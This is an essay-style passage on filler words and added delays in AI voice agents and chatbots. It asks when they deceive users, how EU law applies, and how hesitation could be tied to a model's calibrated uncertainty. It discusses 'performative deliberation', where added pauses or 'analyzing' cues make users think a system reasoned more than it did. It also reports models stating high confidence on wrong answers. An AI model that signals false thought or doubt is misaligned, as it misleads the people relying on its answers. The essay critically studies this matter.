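Many philosophical definitions of deception require an intention to deceive, and often nobody seems to have one. A developer who picks a friendly voice for Bark may not realize that it comes with more fillers. Danaher's definition avoids this problem because it requires only an ulterior end, which can belong to a designer or manufacturer. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, a question he names after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters in Rostand's play.

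Companies usually add decorative hesitation to make an agent sound natural so that callers stay on the line. This ulterior end is rather innocent, and it doesn't depend on callers believing that the agent is in doubt. Few companies would want them to believe that. The argument that such hesitation is deceptive is therefore weaker than it looks when the false belief is about doubt, because the designer gains from the "um" despite that belief. The argument is stronger when users wrongly believe that the agent is thinking. A chatbot that seems to deliberate gets better ratings for thoughtfulness, so a company that added delays for this reason would profit directly from users' mistake.

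Lack of intention is also a poor excuse once a company knows that its product misleads people. Suppose a bar's clock runs ten minutes slow. The owner hasn't deceived anyone by failing to notice. But if customers point it out and the owner leaves it slow because people stay for another drink, the owner is now deceiving them. A company would be in much the same position if it tested its voice agent, found that callers took random "ums" for doubt, and kept them anyway.

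Unfounded hesitation can also come from indifference, which lies between innocence and intent to deceive. Isaac and Bridewell count bullshitting, which shows a reckless disregard for the truth, as a form of deception. KugelAudio's instruction to add a filler whenever a turn comes out perfectly polished is indifferent in this way, because it applies whether or not there is anything to hesitate about. In its defense, the company presumably thinks of fillers as style, and it tells agents to admit in words when they can't help.

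### Deception for the user's benefit

Even if some synthetic hesitation is deceptive, it may be harmless or helpful, like the deception behind a surprise party. This doesn't refute the argument, which concludes only that listeners are deceived, but it does bear on whether designers should stop adding such hesitation.

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, introduced the idea of deception that benefits the user as well as the developer. (Desney Tan is not the Tan who ran the delay experiment.) They were responding to the maxim "good design is honest", which Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* attributes to the designer Dieter Rams. They argued that deception already exists throughout human-computer interaction, and that researchers had concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and ignored the positive uses of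 deception.

*Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars* describes several of Adar's examples. Skype played artificial static during quiet moments in a call so people wouldn't think the line had gone dead. Some progress bars advance steadily while the process behind them runs unevenly. Netflix loaded default recommendations when it lacked the bandwidth for personal ones.

A filler that covers a lookup is most like fake static on a phone line, which led people to the true belief that the call was still connected. A "hmm" during a search does the same. Decorative hesitation is more like a smooth progress bar, which gives a false impression of what the program is doing. The false impression may matter less with the bar, because a person watching it mostly wants to know when the file will be ready and may not care about the stutters it hides, whereas a caller who hears "um, Thursday" cares whether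 the day is right.

Isaac and Bridewell go further and hold that robots *should* sometimes deceive, if it serves a greater good. They also allow for tact that isn't deception. Someone whose friend asks about a poem can say "you must have put a lot of work into it" without breaking the norms of polite conversation. Duplex's "Um, actually, it's for five" seems to be the same kind of tact. Receptionists know that people soften corrections, and few would conclude that the customer was unsure of the number.

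Random "ums" before factual answers are harder to defend as benevolent. They give the company a more natural voice but take away some of the caller's ability to tell good answers from bad. Callers may enjoy the conversation more, but the company could probably provide much of that benefit with a warm tone or informal wording, which need not suggest doubt.

### The dispute over deliberate delay

Tan and colleagues found that people rated delayed answers as more thoughtful. They wrote that makers of writing assistants and research tools "might deliberately pace responses" even when the model could answer sooner. They also suggested that designers could adjust the wait to the kind of task, use medium-length pauses to prompt users to think, and reduce the drawbacks of very long delays.

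Their justification is positive friction, the idea that small, well-chosen slowdowns encourage people to reflect. They cite earlier work in which delays reduced people's overreliance on AI. They suggest that a pause in an educational program could come with a question such as "What would you expect the answer to include?" This seems honest as well as useful, because the benefit comes from what the user does during the pause and would remain even if the program explained that the pause was deliberate.

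Their own experiment offers little support for the idea that people use silent waits productively. Only five participants described doing so, for instance to plan their next question, while far more took the delay as a sign that the system was thinking. Without a prompt, the delay seems to have produced false beliefs more often than reflection.

Tan and colleagues also acknowledge this danger, writing that deliberate delay "sits uneasily between positive friction and potential deception". They worry that novices may trust slow answers more than experts do, and that even short artificial waits could be risky in medicine or finance. They apply Adar and colleagues' model of motive, means and opportunity. The motive may be to help users reflect, the means is the timing, and the opportunity arises because users can't check how long the processing took.

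Tan and colleagues also draw on *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in language models by Yike Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues say that older manipulative designs relied mostly on layouts and menus, whereas a language model can influence people through humanlike conversation, and people may not notice the influence. Tan and colleagues credit the study with identifying "performative deliberation", in which hesitation or slow pacing simulates mental effort and leads users to think the system reasoned more than it did.

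They conclude that delays from real computation need little justification, but that designers who use timing to influence how people interpret an answer should tell people about it or let them control it. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with their recommendation of cues such as "analyzing your request…" to make waiting seem normal and preserve trust. Such a cue is accurate during a real computation but false during an added delay, when the analysis is finished and the program is waiting for a timer. The false cue is worse than silence because it rules out the correct explanation for the delay.

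The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) called the proposal unethical in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*. He accepted the finding but objected to the advice. The participants had believed something untrue, he argued, and researchers who discover a delusion about AI should correct it instead of showing companies how to exploit it. He anticipated the reply that software has always had loading animations. Some of those are manipulative too, he wrote, such as the drawn-out progress bars that people-finding websites use to make a report seem worth paying for. But nobody thinks a progress bar has a mind, whereas a growing number of people think chatbots do.

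Elgan is unfair to the paper in places. He presents the researchers as wanting slow answers so that people will trust them more, though trust ratings didn't change. He says they recommend delays for moral dilemmas, but their four design recommendations don't mention this. He acknowledges their warning about undue trust, but not their request that designers tell users about managed timing.

His main criticism still holds after these corrections. If a delay makes an answer seem more thoughtful only because people think the machine is deliberating, a notice saying "we have delayed this answer" would probably remove the effect. A designer who wants that effect has a reason not to disclose the delay, so the advice to pace responses conflicts with the advice to be open about it. The two are compatible only where the pause helps the user for some other reason, as the question in the educational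 program might.

Elgan's preferred policy is to make every answer as fast as possible. Any remaining delay would then come from real work, and users could learn something from it. This is better than his other suggestion, that random response times might teach people that AI doesn't think as they do. Random timing is another uninformative cue, and people could take a long time to learn that it meant nothing.

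Elgan's follow-up column, *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'*, builds on a proposal by Jesse Gray, a bioethicist at Ghent University, that therapy chatbots should have no humanlike qualities unless the user switches them on. Elgan would extend this by law to all chatbots, with a "deception mode" button that users would have to press each time. Users who pressed it would at least have consented, but a receptionist who gets a call from Duplex has no button to press. Removing every hesitation from a voice can also mislead, because the voice then sounds equally sure of everything.

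### Judging the three kinds

Decorative hesitation is the hardest kind to defend. It is deceptive when a voice gives factual answers, listeners are likely to take the hesitation as a sign of doubt or thought, and the company knows this but keeps the hesitation because it is profitable. If the company does not know, the hesitation is misleading but not deceptive, though a company that sells a voice to thousands of businesses ought to find out how listeners interpret it. Hesitation is usually neither misleading nor deceptive in fiction or casual brainstorming, where listeners have little reason to treat pauses as evidence of doubt or thought.

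Hesitation that covers a delay is honest as long as the delay is real and the filler lasts no longer than the work. A developer who fixes the pause at half a second for every lookup adds a little padding, but hardly enough to matter. A developer who stretches a search from a tenth of a second to four seconds to make it seem thorough is deceiving users.

A filler can truthfully signal a delay and still badly mislead people about how likely an answer is to be wrong, as with the lookup machine whose hesitant answers were its most reliable. The company hasn't deceived anyone merely by letting the machine say "hmm". But if the company has measured this pattern, it could easily replace the "hmm" with "I'm looking that up in your records", and would need a good reason not to.

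Hesitation that reflects a system's real uncertainty isn't deceptive, even though somebody designed it to be noticed. It could become deceptive if used selectively. For example, a shopping assistant might hesitate over doubtful claims about rival products but make equally doubtful claims about its owner's products without a pause. Every "um" would be well founded, but the customer would still get a false impression because the assistant didn't hesitate over its owner's products.

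### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains a ban on manipulation and, in Article 50, a duty to disclose. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

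Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, but not the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

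The Article 5 ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to a timetable from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The Omnibus left it in place. The further prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern "nudification" tools and child sexual abuse material, not hesitation.

Article 5 bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort a person's behavior, as quoted in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025). The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

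An ordinary booking agent's "ums" would almost certainly fall outside the ban, because a caller who rings back to confirm a haircut appointment has not suffered significant harm. The ban might cover an agent that sells risky investments and pauses for a fake "hmm, let me see whether this suits your situation" before recommending the same product to everyone. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the technique changed the customer's decision, and it would be easier to prove that the statement was false than that the pause had an effect.

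Leschanowsky and colleagues write that legal frameworks have largely overlooked deceptive patterns in voice systems. They have some evidence that delivery can affect choices. In research that included two preregistered studies with 343 and 594 people, they changed how fast a synthetic voice said "accept" and "decline" when it asked for permission to use personal data. The changes shifted people toward accepting, in a way the researchers had not fully predicted. They did not test hesitation, and the slower, more halting forecasts in the road-salting experiments had no measurable effect on decisions, so it would be premature to assume that an "um" has the same effect.

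### What "I'm an AI" leaves out

The Commission says disclosure is meant to reduce deception and impersonation and to help people make informed decisions. A voice that opens with "I'm the clinic's AI assistant" does much to achieve this, because the caller then knows that a hesitation doesn't come from a nervous person checking a diary.

But if the assistant then says "um, Thursday at three", the risk of error could be 20%, 4% or 50%, depending on whether its "ums" work like those of the random machine, the lookup machine or the person in the worked example. The introduction would be equally true in all three cases, so it can't help the caller decide whether to check the answer. The machine-readable mark doesn't help either, because it is meant for software and identifies only where the sound came from.

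A fuller disclosure could add "my pauses are a matter of style and don't mean I'm unsure". But the company would have to know this was true, and it may not if it chose the voice for its warmth or trained it on recorded conversations.

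## Tying hesitation to a system's real uncertainty

A company could try to make its assistant's pauses informative instead of telling callers that they mean nothing. The assistant would hesitate more often when its answer was more likely to be wrong, as people do when they search their memory for a fact. A developer would have to estimate each answer's chance of error, correct the estimates against known results, express them in the assistant's speech, and check how much doubt listeners hear. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) names three kinds of confidence that the developer would be trying to match. Internal confidence is the model's own, verbalised confidence is what it puts into words, and perceived confidence is what people take from those words.

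### Estimating the chance of error

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If a question has four numbered options, the probability of the token "2" can serve as the model's confidence in the second one. The model computes this number anyway, so using it takes no extra time. Confidence is harder to measure when the answer is a whole sentence, because the more ways there are to phrase the answer, the less probability each phrasing gets, even if they all state the same fact.

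Repeated sampling gets around this. The developer has the model answer a question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, their disagreement is the entropy

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose someone asks when a swimming pool closes, and the model generates ten answers. If it answers 6:00 nine times and 5:00 once, H is 0.33. If it answers 6:00 five times, 5:00 three times and 8:00 twice, H is 1.03. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer. A model that learned last year's opening hours could give the same wrong time ten times, and H would be 0.

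A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. In a variant called P(True), the model judges whether its answer is true, and the developer measures its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false" instead of a number the model writes.

*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared such methods on three models that take sound as input. The researchers scored one main answer to each question and drew ten more samples to estimate uncertainty. On general questions about speech, music and other sounds, agreement in meaning and P(True) usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. The advantage was less consistent on questions with no answer and on tests of whether models invent sounds that aren't in the recording. A phone system faces similar problems when a caller mumbles or asks about a service that doesn't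 exist.

The confidence a model states is often far too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models answered 16% to 29% of a set of ten-option questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Their token probabilities were better calibrated, though a small model, Gemma 3 4B, still had a calibration error of about 50 points.

Larger models' stated confidence can be misleading too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing which answer came from a 17-year-old. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o stated higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. The task is narrow and odd, but an assistant that based its "ums" on those numbers would have hesitated more before its right answers.

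One reason may be that models favor their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models assigned almost no confidence to some wrong answers when a user supplied them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the model's own. A developer might get a better confidence estimate by presenting the model's answer as someone else's.

### Correcting the estimate

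Developers can reduce overconfidence by testing a system on questions with known answers. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. If two options have scores 3 points apart, the model gives the higher one a 95% probability. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 82%. Developers choose the constant that brings confidence closest to accuracy on the test questions.

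In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) corrected confidence scores from GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen models, none of them among the newest. They used 1,000 factual questions to set the correction and another 1,000 for the main experiments. The models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 16 to 27 points before correction and 0.5 to 3.2 points after it. Rescaled token probabilities had an error of 3 to 11 points.

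This makes corrected stated confidence look like the best choice, but it was still worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error doesn't measure that ability. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence gives the developer no way to decide which answers should start with "um". Separating right answers from wrong ones matters more for hesitation, because a developer can correct numbers that are uniformly too high but can't recover a distinction missing from the estimates.

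Some of that distinction may be available inside the model even when its words don't express it. Kumaran and colleagues found that both token probability and stated confidence captured only part of the information about confidence in Gemma's internal activity. Gemma declined to answer less often when they altered that activity to raise its confidence, and more often when they lowered it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that reads a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steers its stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. But a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see or change the model's internal activity.

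A correction also depends on the kind of questions used to tune it. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of answers containing a given hedging phrase changed significantly with the kind of question. A developer who tuned an assistant on questions about opening hours would need new data before it handled refunds.

Voice systems must also allow for transcription errors. If a system transcribes the question correctly 95% of the time and answers correctly in 90% of those cases, its accuracy is about 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%, assuming that it answers wrongly whenever the transcription is wrong. An estimate based on the transcript alone would be 90%.

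### One closing time, three levels of doubt

The simplest way to make delivery reflect confidence is to instruct the model to match them. A prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) allows fillers such as "uh" only if they "match your actual confidence level". This is the opposite of KugelAudio's fixed quota, but it depends on the model estimating its confidence accurately and following the instruction.

A more controlled method starts with a separate estimate of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a procedure that tags each sentence with a confidence level and supplies hedges suited to each range. A second pass makes the text read better but must not change the level of confidence it expresses.

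People need to rate the hedges, because a developer and a caller may understand "probably" differently. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a language model wrote 50 versions of each answer, from highly confident to a refusal, and people rated the expressions for confidence. A developer could do the same with recordings by generating many deliveries of one answer and keeping those that listeners rate at the right level of confidence.

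Suppose a town pool's phone assistant tells three callers that the pool closes at six. The first asks about an ordinary Sunday, the second about a Sunday in the school holidays and the third about New Year's Day. The assistant's corrected estimates of accuracy are 95%, 75% and 50%. The last column shows how many of 100 similar answers listeners should expect to be right.

| Estimated accuracy | Wording | Delivery | Successful judgment |
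|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | "It closes at six on Sunday." | Prompt start, steady pace, falling tone | 90 to 100 |
| 75% | "I think it closes at six, but holiday hours can differ." | Slightly slower, with a brief pause before "six" | 70 to 80 |
| 50% | "I'm not sure about New Year's Day. It might close at, um, six. Please check before you come." | Slower still, with "um" just before the time | 45 to 55 |

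The "um" comes just before "six" because the time is in doubt, not the date. Kirkland and colleagues also found that a filler in the middle of a sentence lowered perceived confidence more than one at the start.

Keeping "um" for the least reliable answers makes it more informative. Suppose the assistant gives 240 answers at 95%, 100 at 75% and 60 at 50%, and its estimates are accurate. It makes 12 + 25 + 30 = 67 mistakes. If it says "um" only at the lowest level, the likelihood ratio is

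(30/67) ÷ (30/333) ≈ 5

Half of the answers with "um" are wrong, compared with 11% of the rest. These rates match those of the person in the earlier example, so a listener used to that person would judge this assistant correctly from the first call. If the assistant also said "um" at 75%, only 34% of its hesitant answers would be wrong, and the ratio would fall to 2.6.

The developer then has to test the recordings, because people may not perceive the intended level of certainty. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), a robot's "uncertain" delivery included fillers, silent pauses, slow shifts of gaze and pursed lips. The 59 people who rated it found it only slightly uncertain and found the "neutral" version slightly certain.

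An average can also hide disagreement. If half the listeners think the second answer is certainly right and half think it has an even chance, the average is 75%, exactly on target. The test should also require most individual judgments to fall within, say, 15 points of the target. Listeners should hear the wording and the delivery separately as well as together, or the developer won't know whether the "um" adds anything to "I'm not sure".

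Whether callers should check an answer also depends on how long checking takes. If checking the website takes 2 minutes and a wasted trip takes 20, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%, so callers should check after the second and third answers but not the first. If checking took 8 minutes, the threshold would be 40%, and only the third answer would be worth checking.

### Sounding doubtful on command

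English speakers who don't know the village of Happisburgh, which locals pronounce "Hayes-bruh", may hesitate before saying its name. A conventional synthetic voice is likely to say "Hap-pis-burgh" without a pause. *Voice-Cloning Artificial-Intelligence Speakers Can Also Mimic Human-Specific Vocal Expression* (2023) begins with this example and examines whether cloned voices can reproduce the sound of confidence or doubt.

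Ten Mandarin speakers each recorded 30 statements in a neutral, a confident and a doubtful tone. The researchers used Huawei's voice assistant to make six clones of each speaker, training each clone on 15 recordings in a single tone. Every clone then read all 30 statements. Including the originals, there were 2,700 clips.

Software trained on human recordings correctly identified the tone of 72% of new human clips and 53% to 54% of the clones' clips, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The clones therefore reproduced part of the difference between a confident and a doubtful tone, though the researchers did not test whether listeners could hear it.

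The clone's tone did not depend on how certain a statement was. A clone trained on recordings of doubtful-sounding speech read "Mohe is the coldest place in China in winter" in the same tone as everything else, although the researchers had chosen it as a well-known fact. Even the human speakers were following instructions about how to sound. The experiment shows that developers can control how doubtful a voice sounds, but they would still need an estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong to decide when to use that tone.

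A follow-up, *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), did include listeners. Forty native Chinese speakers rated 320 confident and doubtful clips, half human and half cloned, on 16 qualities. Clips that sounded more confident generally got better ratings, and the link was stronger for cloned voices, especially on social qualities. A confident tone on a wrong answer might therefore help a machine's reputation more than a person's. But the same listeners rated both confidence and the other qualities, so people who liked a clip may have rated it highly on everything.

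Research on robot movement offers a closer precedent than the voice experiments, which don't connect delivery to an internal estimate of uncertainty. According to *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), Hough and Schlangen had a simple robot express different degrees of internal uncertainty through how it carried out a task. Observers judged the robot's uncertainty more reliably when its movements were designed to express it.

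### Where the link can break

Timing is difficult when a voice model delegates a question to a second model, because the voice model's opening "hmm" comes before the second model has an answer. The developer could keep the opening neutral, have the second model return an uncertainty estimate with its answer, and save any hesitation for the sentence that gives the answer.

The better estimates also take more computation. Token probability is available immediately, while repeated sampling requires generating ten more answers. If the system draws extra samples only for doubtful questions, the delay will be a truthful sign of doubt.

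Hedging correct answers by mistake can undo much of the benefit of hedging wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a collaborative task. When only wrong turns were hedged, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. In another condition, 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell by about 16 points, which was not statistically significant, while acceptance of the hedged correct turns fell from 87% to 49%. For every 100 hedges, people accepted roughly 11 fewer errors and 11 fewer correct answers. People apparently trusted mistaken hedges too, so a developer can't count on users to filter them out.

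The same experiment slightly eases another worry, that listeners will take "um" as a sign of general incompetence. Well-placed hedges did not significantly reduce trust in the correct turns without them. Ratings of competence also stayed steady when fillers were used in Jacka and colleagues' picture game. Hesitation works as intended if people rely less on an answer that has an even chance of being wrong. It becomes a problem if they also start doubting answers that have a 95% chance of being right. A developer could check for this by measuring trust in those answers before and after listeners hear several hesitant ones. A company may still worry that customers will prefer a rival whose assistant never sounds unsure.

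Confidence estimates that work in one language may fail in another. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam-style questions in English and several African languages. Stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English. In the African languages, the calibration error was 56 points for stated confidence and 43 points for token probability. A hesitation rule based on the English results would be much less reliable for speakers of those languages, who could not tell this from how the system sounds.

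Synthetic voices, like people, differ in how often they hesitate. *Umm... With Transformers?* (2026) separates changes within a speaker from differences between speakers in about 4,000 hours of parliamentary speech in four Slavic languages. A company that offers several voices would similarly need to judge each voice against its own usual rate of "um".

Finally, the tone may contradict the words, which could easily happen if one program writes "It's definitely six" and another adds an "um" before "six". Becker and colleagues cite research on synthetic speech in which words such as "well" and "right" conveyed uncertainty more strongly than tone, and the two together conveyed it most strongly. "Definitely" might therefore outweigh the "um", but a developer would do better to base the wording and the delivery on the same estimate of uncertainty.

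### Other ways to tell the caller

A company could avoid most of this work by removing fillers. This takes little effort and prevents false signals of uncertainty, so it is better than random "ums" for an information line. But a uniformly fluent voice sounds equally sure of its good and bad answers. *Preserving Pragmatic Integrity* also hypothesizes that removing hesitations from training data contributes to overconfidence in language models. If so, developers might want to keep hesitations in the data even if they leave them out of the finished voice.

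If a system states its uncertainty in words, the caller learns what is in doubt, which "um" alone doesn't convey. Kim and colleagues' medical experiment suggests that this can help people reject wrong answers. But like hesitation, the words need to be based on a good estimate of the system's uncertainty. Research cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* found that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence.

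Numbers are more exact. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier research in which percentages improved people's performance and helped them trust a system to the right degree. It also notes that people interpret phrases such as "very confident" very differently. A statement such as "I'm right about three times in four on questions like this" avoids that problem, but it sounds odd on the phone and takes longer to say. It can also suggest more precision than the estimate has. Numbers make most sense when the caller has to weigh risks or expense, as with a medical test or an expensive booking.

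Instead of hesitating, a system can explain a delay by naming the action it is taking, as OpenAI recommends for preambles. This doesn't tell the caller how reliable the result will be, so it works best if the system also states its uncertainty plainly when it gives the answer.

An openly non-human sound, such as a soft pulse, could also signal in any language that the system is searching. Software could start the sound when the search begins and stop it when the result comes back, so the signal would be accurate. People would have to learn what it meant, but they would have less reason to hear doubt in it than in a human "um".

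The closest evidence is about machine-like voices rather than processing sounds. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made a diagnosis and then received advice from an AI that agreed or disagreed with them, in either a humanlike or a machine-like voice. The voice made no significant difference to how often they changed their diagnosis, how confident they were or how long they took. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference, but they don't support the hope that a robotic voice alone will make people more careful.

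When an assistant can tell that an answer is doubtful, expressing the doubt may not be the most useful response. It could look the answer up, ask the caller to repeat the question or pass the call to a person. Kuan and colleagues tested a version of this by using uncertainty to decide when a model should switch to a way of reasoning that takes more computation. Switching helped only where the other way of reasoning was better. For the New Year's Day question, checking the current timetable would be better than hesitating, even if the hesitation accurately reflected the assistant's uncertainty.

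There is still a case for keeping some disfluency. Jacka and colleagues cite research suggesting that artificial disfluencies can make speech seem more natural, increase engagement and help manage turn-taking. For example, a short "um" can keep a caller from talking over an assistant that is about to continue. Becker and colleagues write that a humanlike manner can help build comfort and rapport in health care and education, where people may be reluctant to talk to something that sounds like a recording.

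Developers can get much of this benefit by choosing where the fillers go. "So, um, is there anything else?" contains no factual claim for a caller to doubt, nor does an "mm-hm" while the caller is talking. But an "um" just before a time, a price or a dose could make the caller doubt it, so the assistant should use one there only when it has a tested reason to doubt the answer.
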